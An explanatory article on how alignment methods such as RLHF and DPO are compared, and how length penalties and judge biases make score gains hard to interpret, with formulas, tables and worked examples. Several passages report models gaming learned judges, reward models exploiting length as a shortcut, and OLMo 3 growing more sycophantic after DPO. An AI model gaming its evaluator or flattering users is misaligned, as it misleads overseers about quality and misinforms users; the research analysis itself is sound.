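# Telling genuine fixes from evaluator artifacts when alignment methods are compared

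## How alignment methods are compared, and why a higher score is ambiguous

Alignment methods train a language model further after its initial training on text, to make its answers more helpful, honest or safe. To compare two methods, researchers usually give the same prompts to a model trained with each and score the answers. Human grading is slow and expensive, so most scores come from another model. A higher score may therefore mean that a method produces better answers, or only that it produces answers that the grading model tends to score highly.

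A higher score is most awkward to interpret when it comes from a crude adjustment. Suppose a researcher notices that trained models ramble, and subtracts a fixed amount of reward for every token (the word fragments that models read and write). The score rises, perhaps past that of a mathematically derived method. The penalty is a genuine fix if the answers improved, but the gain is an evaluator artifact if they only moved closer to what the grader scores highly.

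### From preference pairs to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it in three stages. The model first learns to imitate good answers. It then writes several answers to each prompt, and people mark which they prefer. A prompt with one preferred and one rejected answer is a preference pair, and many thousands of pairs train a reward model, which gives any answer a number. The usual link between numbers and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model:

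P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a lead of one unit gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted preferences fit the ones people gave.

In the third stage the language model practises against the reward model. Reinforcement learning raises the average of

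r(x, y) − β log [π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π₀ the model it started from. The second term is a penalty for drifting, and β sets its strength. The penalty matters because a reward model is only accurate near the kind of answers it has seen. Far from them, high reward may mean very little.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution: the best π is π₀ multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the model itself, as β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that anyone can minimise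 directly on the pairs:

−log σ(β log [π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), has no separate reward model to inspect, but it still has an evaluator, which is whoever or whatever labelled the pairs.

The preferences used in training increasingly come from models too. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of open models, the developers collected answers from 24 models and had a large Qwen model grade each for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The best-graded answer to each prompt became the preferred one and the worst-graded the rejected one. Half of the DPO data for OLMo 3, another open model, was made without a grader. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answers and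 a 0.6-billion-parameter model the rejected ones, on the assumption that the larger model's answers would be better. After the DPO stage, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often as before, which was presumably unintended.

### Two evaluators, and what they stand for

Testing uses a second evaluator, typically an LLM judge, which is a language model with grading instructions. The judge reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. A system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, with a tie usually counting as half. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that appear in nearly every paper on the subject, both work roughly this way, comparing each system's answers against a fixed set.

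Both evaluators are proxies, and it matters whether they stand in for people's preferences or for facts. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judge models re-grade 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between anonymous systems. The correlation between a judge's ranking of nine systems and the voters' ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, depending on the judge (1 would be the same order). But as Han and Kim stress, the votes record preference, and a judge that disagrees with them may be more correct. Such disagreement is an error if the target is what voters like, but it may not be if the target is factual accuracy.

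A program can often check answers in mathematics or code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that work in these areas often skips preference tuning because a model can game a learned judge. Most advice, explanation and conversation can't be checked by a program, so the risk of gaming remains.

### What a measured gain contains

A simple equation keeps the pieces apart:

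**measured gain = gain in quality + (change in a feature × the evaluator's extra sensitivity to that feature) + noise**

All three terms are in win-rate points. The gain in quality is the gain a grader would report if it agreed perfectly with the target. The feature can be any property of an answer that a method might change, such as length, formatting or expressed confidence. A genuine fix has a positive first term, while an evaluator artifact is a gain that comes from the second term.

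If readers like longer answers because they contain more, that preference reflects quality, and Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *A Long Way to Go* that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise. Only the credit an evaluator gives for length beyond that is bias. The benchmark *PRIMEAPE* (2026) comes close to measuring this directly, because it compares judges' preference for longer answers with that of human annotators. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, while the small model Phi-4-mini favoured them 2.0 points less. When the annotators called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. If those ties were real, an unbiased judge would pick it about 50% of the time.

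*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a related, more formal measure of this sensitivity as the weight a feature receives in the best linear approximation of a reward. This weight includes all the reward given for the feature, whether or not it is deserved. It also depends on the answers used to measure it, so a value from a fixed evaluation set may not hold for the answers a newly trained model writes. The equation here has the same weakness. It is also linear, although win rates cannot exceed 100%, and includes only one feature, although real training shifts several at once. It is still adequate for gains of a few points.

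In a hypothetical comparison, two length corrections start from the same model, and the same judge grades both. The scores have no noise, but the judge penalizes length too heavily, deducting 4 points more than it should for every 100 extra tokens.

| Invented numbers | Correction A | Correction B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average length | −25 tokens | −200 tokens |
| Gain from the judge's liking for brevity | +1 point | +8 points |
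| Gain in quality | +5 points | −2 points |
| Measured gain | +6 points | +6 points |

Under correction A, the model stops restating the question and uses most of the saved space to work through the problem. Under correction B, it only writes less, and sometimes drops a step the reader needed. Both corrections get the same benchmark score. With a judge that had no extra sensitivity to length, the same answers would score +5 for A and −2 for B. With a judge that over-rewarded length by as much as this one under-rewards it, they would score +4 and −10. A researcher sees the lengths and the bottom row, but not the two rows between.

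### Four explanations for the same gain

One possibility is that the correction repaired a flaw in training. In DPO, a well-known candidate is the log-ratio in the loss, which is a sum over tokens, so long answers can build up large rewards merely by being long. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.02 in two answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 400. The sums are 2 and 8. With β at 0.1, the loss treats the longer answer as 65% likely to be the preferred one, even though the model has moved equally far on each token. *Limite 1B* (2026), a small language model, was trained with a loss that corrects for this by dividing each sum by the answer's length, which removes the gap in this example. The defect is real and easy to fix, but we can't tell from the algebra whether fixing it also makes the answers better.

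A higher score may also come from a correction that happens to suit a quirk of the test. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and counted a tie as the right verdict. On a scale from −1 (always preferring the shorter answer) to +1 (always preferring the longer), Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. A length penalty would therefore lower a method's score substantially with Llama and raise it slightly with Claude, even if the answers were identical. However, a reader who dislikes padding would not call those pairs ties, so part of the −0.12 may reflect good judgement. Similarly, *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that Arena-Hard's standard instructions tell the judge to consider concision, so brief answers earn points by design. Whether that is bias depends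 on what the model's users want.

A higher score can reflect both a real improvement and an evaluator's bias, and this is probably the most common case. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), models trained on specially curated examples wrote about 340 words per answer, against the baseline's 152. The study treats some of that length as part of the intended effect, but it could not rule out that assessors also rewarded verbosity for its own sake. Similarly, *Apertus 1.5* reports that during the larger model's preference stage, its AlpacaEval score rose from 25.9 to 59.4 while its average chat answer grew from 253 to 495 tokens. Length is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the reinforcement-learning stage just before had cut answers from 367 to 253 tokens and the score had still risen slightly. Scores on checkable tests were mixed. MATH, a set of competition problems,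 rose from 45.8 to 52.8, but the reasoning suite BBH fell from 75.2 to 66.7. Some real improvement seems likely, but we can't tell from the score how many of the 33.5 additional AlpacaEval points it accounts for.

Scores also vary by chance. A win rate near 50% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a single result can be 4 points from its true value. Using different random seeds in training adds more variation, as does trying ten settings and reporting the best. With about 120 votes per pair of systems, Han and Kim found a statistically clear human preference in only 23 of 33 pairs. Many published improvements are smaller than the gaps that those votes were too few to detect.

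### When the two evaluators share a bias

The judge's bias can make a correction look too good, but it can also hide the flaw that the correction removes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reward model rewards length too much and training adds 150 tokens of padding, which lowers quality by 3 points. If the test judge also favors length, by 2 points per 100 tokens, the padding adds 3 points to the score and hides the loss. Removing the padding later raises quality by 3 points, but the score also loses the 3 points that the padding added, so the repair looks useless. With a slightly more biased judge, the repair would look harmful.

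*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews earlier findings that reward models learn length as a shortcut and that GPT-4, as a judge, favours longer answers of comparable quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that four judges chose the longer of two news summaries in 74% of decided cases. The figure was 57% once every summary had to meet the same length budget.

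*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) contains a possible case of a hidden improvement. Adding its new method, ComPO, to DPO raised one Mistral model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score, but the model's unadjusted Arena-Hard score was 10.5, against 14.4 for plain DPO. Its answers averaged 468 tokens, against 513. A judge that favors longer answers would produce this pattern, though the paper does not claim that as the cause. By a rough calculation, the Arena-Hard drop is also not far outside the range expected from chance on 500 prompts.

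A judge can also favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured this bias with a leakage score, which averaged 19.3% when the data came from a model descended from the judge and trained on the same instructions, 8.9% when generator and judge belonged to the same model series, and 2.8% when they came from different series. The Apertus developers faced less of this risk because they labelled with Qwen and tested on AlpacaEval with GPT-4.1, but using different families does not prevent a bias toward longer responses that both families share.

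The size of this preference is not settled for a given judge either. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found a verbosity bias below 0.011 in every one, but warned against generalising the result. GPT-4o-mini had the largest value, 0.010, and had also ranked highest in *PRIMEAPE*, with a gap of 11.3 points. The two figures use different scales and are not directly comparable, but only the first looks negligible. Anyone who wants to subtract a judge's bias from a score needs its value for the specific prompts, instructions and answers being used.

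### Why the derivation does not decide it

A method's theoretical pedigree should not break a tie between methods. Rafailov and colleagues call DPO "theoretically-justified", and their derivation shows that it optimizes the same objective as RLHF if the Bradley–Terry model holds. The derivation does not show that the preference labels reward the right things. A fixed penalty per token may seem like a hack, but it can be added directly to the reward. The same exact solution then applies to the new reward, so the result is optimal for a slightly different objective.

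Dividing by length is an even odder case because it removes a defect that comes from the exact derivation. The derivation produces a sum over tokens, which lets length affect the reward. The normalised quantity departs from that derivation and is no longer strictly a probability.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a broader comparison. When DPO and its successors went through the same training stages and were tuned equally carefully, the successors' reported advantages often disappeared. It made little difference whether a method's scoring formula was derived from the RLHF objective or used an odds ratio instead. Results depended more on whether the loss compared the two answers in a pair or treated each separately. The main instruction-following results are still win rates from LLM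 judges on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, so the equation above applies to them as well.

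## Benchmark comparisons: the record of the length penalty

The length penalty, which subtracts reward in proportion to length, is about the simplest correction anyone has proposed, and researchers often use it as a baseline for more sophisticated methods. In these comparisons it sometimes loses badly, sometimes comes close and sometimes wins. How much a result establishes depends partly on how carefully the researchers set up each method.

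### Training on length alone

Much of the case against length comes from Singhal and colleagues, who trained Llama-7B models with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, on three preference datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons between long answers to questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical site Stack Exchange, with upvotes used as preferences. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of synthetic dialogue, in which the worse reply came from a model that was prompted, for example, to be unhelpful.

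Training lengthened answers from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD, and reward rose too. To measure how much of this rise came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the trained model's reward with the starting model's in each bucket. The weighted average of those differences is the gain at equal length. On WebGPT it was 0.02 out of a total gain of 0.82, or about 2%. It was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the starting answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

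The WebGPT figure is shaky because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model kept answers to about 120 tokens, and the share rose to 15%. That is still low, though some of the reward for length may be justified.

Singhal and colleagues then discarded the reward model altogether and trained on a reward that depends only on length:

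R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

Here L is a target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly L tokens gets 1, and an answer half as long gets 0.5, regardless of its content. The evaluator was AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. Each setting used 500 test prompts.

| Win rate against the starting model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
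|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The differences between the first two rows are within chance. A preference for long answers among the simulated annotators doesn't fit the third row well. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. RLCD shows the same pattern. When Singhal and colleagues removed the penalty for drifting, RLCD answers grew to 163 tokens and the win rate fell to 51%. They suggest that the penalty blocks easy ways of writing more, such as repetition, so the model has to become more descriptive. If so, a reward based only on length accidentally produced some real improvement.

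If a length-only reward matches a learned reward model on a benchmark, a good score there can't show that the reward model learned anything about content. It may have, but showing that would require other evidence.

The same paper contains an early test of a length penalty, which added (1 − len(y)/N)σ to the reward, where N is a maximum length and σ is a running estimate of how much rewards vary. On WebGPT and Stack, training with this penalty failed and reward never rose. On RLCD, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72 and won 44% of comparisons with standard PPO. A judge that unduly favors longer answers could produce that loss even if quality had held steady, so the RLCD result is weak evidence against the penalty.

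Singhal and colleagues got a more informative result by balancing the Stack pairs so that, at each difference in length, people had preferred the longer answer as often as the shorter. The model trained on these pairs wrote 148 tokens per answer, against 257 for standard PPO, and won 57% of comparisons with it. A bias towards longer answers cannot explain this win, since the winning model's answers were 42% shorter. However, the model trained on balanced data lost to standard PPO on RLCD, and on WebGPT balancing left the reward model barely better than chance at picking the preferred answer.

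### What each correction assumes about length

The **linear penalty** in its usual form is

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − α|y|

where |y| is the length of the answer and α a constant. A common setting is 0.001 per character, so 1,000 extra characters cost one unit of reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that turns an even contest into a 27% chance for the longer answer. The penalty assumes that undeserved credit grows in a straight line, at the same rate for short and long answers and for every prompt. It leaves room for good answers to be longer on average, but somebody has to know the right α.

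In DPO, starting from the penalised reward adds one term to the loss:

−log σ(β log [π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] + α(|preferred| − |rejected|))

If the preferred answer is the longer one, the new term already accounts for part of the preference and the model learns less from the pair. Ryan Park and colleagues proposed a length-regularised DPO of this kind in 2024. **Length normalisation**, which Limite 1B used, divides each log-ratio by length instead:

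−log σ((β/|preferred|) log [π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − (β/|rejected|) log [π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

This method needs no α. It assumes that the problem comes from summing over tokens, so it can leave a bias in place if the people or models that labelled the pairs favoured long answers.

**Local regression** estimates the bias from the reward model's own scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a reward splits into a true part and a part that depends only on length, r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(|y|). Their method takes a large batch of scored answers. For each length it fits a line through the scores of answers with similar lengths, giving closer ones more weight, and reads off the typical reward r̂ at that length. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. The corrected gap between two answers is

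[r(y₁) − r(y₂)] − [r̂(|y₁|) − r̂(|y₂|)]

The fitted curve can be nonlinear, and it adapts to each reward model, but Huang and colleagues have to assume that the true difference in quality averages zero at any pair of lengths. If longer answers in the batch really are better, the regression removes the reward they deserve along with the length bias.

**Separate heads** build the split into the reward model. The best-known design, ODIN, has two outputs:

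r(x, y) = r_quality(x, y) + r_length(x, y)

Training fits the sum to the preference pairs while pushing the correlation between r_quality and length towards zero, and only r_quality is used afterwards. ODIN therefore also assumes that quality and length are unrelated, but it enforces this only for linear relationships. A reward that peaks at medium length and falls off on both sides could have zero correlation with length and still depend heavily on it.

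Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, object that ODIN and the length penalty both assume a linear relationship between length and reward. They instead train a small network to fit a non-linear curve that predicts reward from length alone, then train the reward model to fit the preferences while staying uncorrelated with that prediction. In their data, the curve rose steadily up to about 100 tokens and then flattened. They concede that human preference may not be independent of length.

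### The same constant in different experiments

Huang and colleagues first compared the penalty with local regression on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is fixed in advance. Across 33 reward models, the penalty alone clearly improved results, and regression applied on top of it raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average. No LLM judge graded these results, so a judge's preferences can't explain them, but the lengths of the benchmark's correct answers still could.

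The penalty was less dependable when reward models ranked 184 systems from AlpacaEval. It made one model's ranking worse and had no effect on another's. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the rewards. In an invented example, a reward model gives 1,000-character answers 2.0 on average and 2,000-character answers 3.0. One long answer scores 3.4 and a short one 2.6. The raw gap is 0.8 in favour of the long answer, and both regression and a penalty of 0.001 per character turn it into −0.2. If every reward is ten times smaller, regression gives −0.02 and still favours the short answer, but the penalty gives −0.92, and the shorter answer will win almost regardless of content. If every reward is ten times larger, the penalty hardly matters.

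The effect of a length penalty also depends on how much paired responses typically differ in length. About 60% of RewardBench pairs differ by less than 600 characters, compared with under 40% in the AlpacaEval data, so the same penalty constant has a larger effect on the AlpacaEval data. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that some newer reward models already penalise verbosity. For those models, a length penalty shifts scores in the wrong direction.

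Despite this, 0.001 has become a default. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, used it for their baseline. Their own method, DIR, trains the reward model to maximise

I(predicted preference; prompt and answers) − λ I(predicted preference; which answer is longer)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Unlike correlation, it registers dependence of any shape. They tried seven values of λ from 0.1 to 10 and kept the one with the best balance between RewardBench accuracy and remaining bias. The penalty got no such search.

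The main evaluation used nine benchmarks with known answers. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, DIR raised average accuracy from 62.8 to 66.2, while the penalty lowered it to 61.4. The harm from the penalty looks real because scores fell by 8 points on the school mathematics test GSM8K and 10 on the programming test HumanEval, neither of which depends on a judge's preference for style. But the drop may only show that a penalty of 0.001 was too strong for this reward model. With a less heavily trained starting model, the penalty raised the average by 0.9 points and DIR raised it by 3.6.

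TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, accounts for 2.6 of the 3.4 points in DIR's average gain. Accuracy on it rose from 32.6 to 55.9. Without it, the average gain is 0.9 points. Reinforcement learning on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to teach a model that much trivia. More likely, the model began to phrase answers in a form that the checker accepts. If so, much of the gain is an evaluator artifact, even though the evaluator is only an answer checker.

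Li and colleagues also had a large Qwen model judge answers on Arena-Hard. DIR won 54.3% of comparisons with the baseline and used 679 tokens per answer instead of 754. Some of this lead may come from Arena-Hard's instruction to consider concision. The length penalty would probably have benefited from that instruction too. The paper's MT-Bench and AlpacaEval tables, which also rely on LLM judges, do not include the penalty.

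A second comparison in the paper is between DIR and Park's length-controlled DPO. For two starting models, the length-controlled version beat plain DPO by 2.3 and 2.5 points on Arena-Hard, but by only 0.01 and 0.2 points on the nine benchmarks. An artifact would produce this pattern of higher judged scores and flat accuracy. For one of the models, though, answers were only 9 tokens shorter, which is too small a difference for a preference for brevity to explain a 2.5-point gain, and chance is at least as good an explanation.

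Zhao and colleagues' test of the non-linear fit has the opposite problem, a penalty that was probably too weak. They do not give its coefficient. GPT-4 compared each system's AlpacaEval answers with the starting model's, and the main score was the length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result at equal length. In one test, each reward model picked the best of eight answers from a Qwen model:

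| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 68.3 | 73.8 | 638 |
| Length penalty | 69.2 | 74.5 | 620 |
| ODIN | 71.4 | 75.6 | 512 |
| Non-linear fit | 72.6 | 76.4 | 543 |

The penalty shortened answers by only 3%, so the comparison provides little evidence of what a well-chosen penalty could do.

In an ablation in the same paper, Zhao and colleagues replaced the small network with a straight line and left the rest of the training unchanged. The length-controlled win rate was 71.7, about three quarters of the way from the uncorrected model to the full method. The 0.9-point gap to the full method could be due to chance. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from removing the link with length during training, not from the shape of the curve.

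The gain is harder than most to dismiss as an artifact. When the Qwen model was trained with DPO on labels from the corrected reward model, its raw win rate rose from 61.7 to 67.3 even though its answers were 30% shorter, and a judge that favours length would have pushed the score down. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions, the same model improved from 17.4 to 19.0. This is consistent with a genuine fix, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

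### An outright win for the penalty

The penalty's best result comes from a paper that presents it as inferior. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) look for neurons in a reward model whose activity tracks length or other surface features, such as bold text and exclamation marks. They hold those neurons at their median values when the model scores an answer, on the assumption that the neurons carry mostly bias and little information about quality. The researchers chose the number of neurons in 100 search trials on 500 RewardBench pairs, but they kept the penalty at 0.001 per character and local regression at its original settings.

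Two reward models, the small GRM and the larger FsfairX, then labelled answers to 60,000 prompts, and two language models were trained on the labels with DPO. GPT-4 Turbo judged the trained models on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o graded them from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. The table gives each score first without the penalty, then with it.

| Language model and reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench | Characters |
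|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 37.5 → 44.5 | 47.5 → 40.2 | 7.45 → 7.29 | 2,193 → 1,571 |
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 37.8 → 44.0 | 49.7 → 46.9 | 7.64 → 7.60 | 2,368 → 1,881 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 58.8 → 61.5 | 57.2 → 50.0 | 8.01 → 7.84 | 1,779 → 1,400 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 55.3 → 61.0 | 58.6 → 54.6 | 8.07 → 8.16 | 1,931 → 1,611 |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise the raw win rate, which the penalty lowered in all four settings, and MT-Bench, which it lowered in three. Local regression also lowered each of these scores in three settings. Shinoda's team suggests that both corrections penalise long answers more than necessary. Their own neuron method mostly avoided these losses. But the penalty achieved the highest length-controlled win rate in all four settings, beating local regression, the neuron method and even labels from a reward model with 70 billion parameters, although GRM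 has only 2 billion.

Both win rates come from the same judge's verdicts on the same answers, so they differ only because of the adjustment for length. If the judge gives length too much credit, the raw win rate makes the penalty look worse than it is. The adjustment may also remove credit that longer answers deserve, which would make the penalty look better than it is. For Llama with GRM, the true change could then be anywhere from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 7.

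The training labels are a reason to doubt the higher figure. GRM preferred the longer answer in 55% of pairs without the penalty and in 26% with it, so the penalty mostly replaced a weak preference for long answers with a strong preference for short ones. Llama's length-controlled win rate still rose by 7 points, slightly more than with FsfairX, which had a larger bias to correct because it preferred the longer answer in 63% of pairs.

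The pattern holds across all nine versions of the reward models, corrected and uncorrected, for which Shinoda and colleagues report how often the model preferred the longer answer. The rank correlation between this share and the resulting length-controlled win rate is about −0.92 for both Llama and Gemma. The win rate rose as the share fell, with no sign of levelling off at an even split. GRM with the penalty had the lowest share and the best length-controlled win rate, but the worst raw win rate and MT-Bench score of any trained version. An adjustment that over-rewards brevity would produce these results, but they are also possible if the longer answers in this data really were worse, since an even split is not necessarily right.

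The adjustment can explain only part of the improvement. Training Llama on GRM's penalised labels raised its raw win rate from 32.1 to 40.2 and shortened its answers by 20%. A judge that favours length could not have produced that gain, although it comes from DPO and the penalty together.

Separate evidence that the penalty improved the reward models themselves comes from RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can choose between a correct and an incorrect answer in different styles. The penalty had the best overall accuracy of the three corrections for both reward models. With FsfairX, accuracy fell by 6.0 points when the correct answer had the more elaborate style, but rose by 9.7 when it had the plainer one. This is an improvement in choosing between existing answers, but it does not show that a model trained on those choices will write better ones. A test with fixed answers, such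 as TruthfulQA, could have helped with that question, but Shinoda and colleagues ran it only for their own method and the uncorrected reward models.

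## Controlled tests of the evaluator

In Shinoda and colleagues' experiments, the length penalty lowered raw win rates but raised length-controlled ones. Training more models would not show which measure to believe, because that depends on how much credit the judge gives for length and how much of that credit the longer answers deserve. Researchers can investigate this without changing the training methods. They can adjust the verdicts statistically, rewrite answers and see how the scores change, submit answers that ought to lose, or compare the judge's rankings with results that a program can check.

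### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer all of them, and a judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of those probabilities. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the average would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the verdicts:

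P(model beats baseline) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψγ)

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of d, and φ is how strongly the verdict depends on length. In the last term, γ is the difficulty of the instruction and ψ is how much difficulty matters for this model. Because tanh levels off toward −1 and 1, the first few hundred extra characters count for more than the next few hundred.

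The second step is to set d to zero, which deletes the length term, and predict every verdict again:

length-controlled win rate = average of σ(θ + ψγ)

An invented example, which omits the instruction term, shows what this does. On half of the instructions, a model's answers are as long as the baseline's and win 40% of the time. On the other half, they are 600 characters longer and win 60% of the time, so the raw win rate is 50%. The length differences have a standard deviation of 300, so the length feature is 0 for the first half and tanh(2), or 0.96, for the second. The equal-length answers give σ(θ) = 0.4, so θ is −0.41. The longer ones give σ(−0.41 + 0.96φ) = 0.6, so φ is 0.84. Removing the length term gives a predicted win rate of σ(−0.41), or 40%. The regression attributes the whole difference between the two halves to length, and it would do so even if the longer answers had won more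 often because those questions needed more explanation.

Some of this model's answers were the same length as the baseline's. Suppose instead that half of its answers are 600 characters longer than the baseline's and win 50%, and half are 1,200 characters longer and win 60%. The length features are now tanh(2) and tanh(4), which are 0.964 and 0.999. Because these values are so close, φ has to be about 11.5 for the regression to fit the 10-point difference in win rate, and the predicted win rate at equal length is then near zero. Dubois and colleagues penalise large values of φ, which guards against results this extreme. Still, the corrected score of a model that always writes more than the baseline is an extrapolation and depends partly on the strength of that penalty.

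Regression cannot always separate the effect of length from the effect being tested. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) used the same kind of adjustment on reward models. In its test of gender bias, swapping the pronoun changed sentence length by a constant amount, so the two effects could not be separated. In a test of utilitarian moral judgement, the adjustment worked but barely changed the result. Every reward model preferred longer options, and a lead of ten tokens would turn an even choice into a preference of roughly 67% to 80%. Yet accuracy at equal length stayed within 0.03 of raw accuracy. An evaluator can therefore have a clear length bias that leaves a particular score almost unchanged, presumably because the longer option is wrong about as often as it is right.

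On AlpacaEval the adjustment makes a large difference. Dubois and colleagues told models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible, and compared the results with the models' ordinary answers:

| Model | Raw win rate: ordinary, concise, detailed | Length-controlled: ordinary, concise, detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0, 22.9, 64.3 | 50.0, 41.9, 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7, 9.2, 24.4 | 25.3, 18.2, 30.3 |
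| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3, 13.7, 24.6 | 23.7, 23.0, 23.2 |

One sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's raw score by up to 41 points, and the correction removed about three quarters of that range. Concise answers still lost 8 points after correction, which may be because the correction left some of the judge's bias in place or because the short answers omitted something useful.

Correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking of 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). One GPT-4 version with short answers climbed 20 places, while the models that fell furthest were open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues take this as a sign that open models had exploited the judge's preference for length.

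### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Human votes can reward length and formatting too. Chatbot Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength β. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style terms:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄)

Each z term is the difference between the two answers in number of tokens, headers, bold passages or lists, divided by the total for both answers. Each w term is the weight that voters give to that difference. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33.

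All models share the same four weights, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate φ for each model. Sharing the weights eases the extrapolation problem, because the correction for a model that always writes at length can be estimated from comparisons between other models. But it assumes that voters reward an extra paragraph equally no matter which model wrote it.

With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest weight. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the features. More could be added, but controlling for each new feature removes more of the difference between models, and some of that difference may be quality.

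### When adjusting for length removes real quality

A longer answer may contain a worked example or a warning that a shorter one lacks. If so, controlling for length removes credit the answer deserves. Whether the adjustment is appropriate depends on the role length plays in the comparison, which the two papers describe differently. Dubois and colleagues call length a mediator, while Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang refer to confounders.

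A confounder influences both the thing under study and the outcome, so it makes them look related when they may not be. Suppose a laboratory tests its own method with an instruction to answer in detail, and tests a rival's method without it. The instruction is part of neither method, but it raises the score of the laboratory's own. The laboratory should give both models the same instruction or, if it can't, adjust for the difference.

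A mediator is a step on the way from cause to effect. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that the path through a mediator is one of the ways the cause has its effect. In a comparison of training methods, length is usually a mediator because the method changes the length of the answers, and the length changes the verdict. Adjusting for length then answers the narrower question of how the methods would compare if they produced equally long answers.

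That narrower question suits a researcher who wants to know whether a method does anything besides lengthen answers. A developer who only wants to know which model people will prefer is better served by the figure that isn't adjusted for length, provided that the judge rewards length about as much as people do. Neither figure isolates the gain in quality, because that would require removing only the undeserved part of the credit for length.

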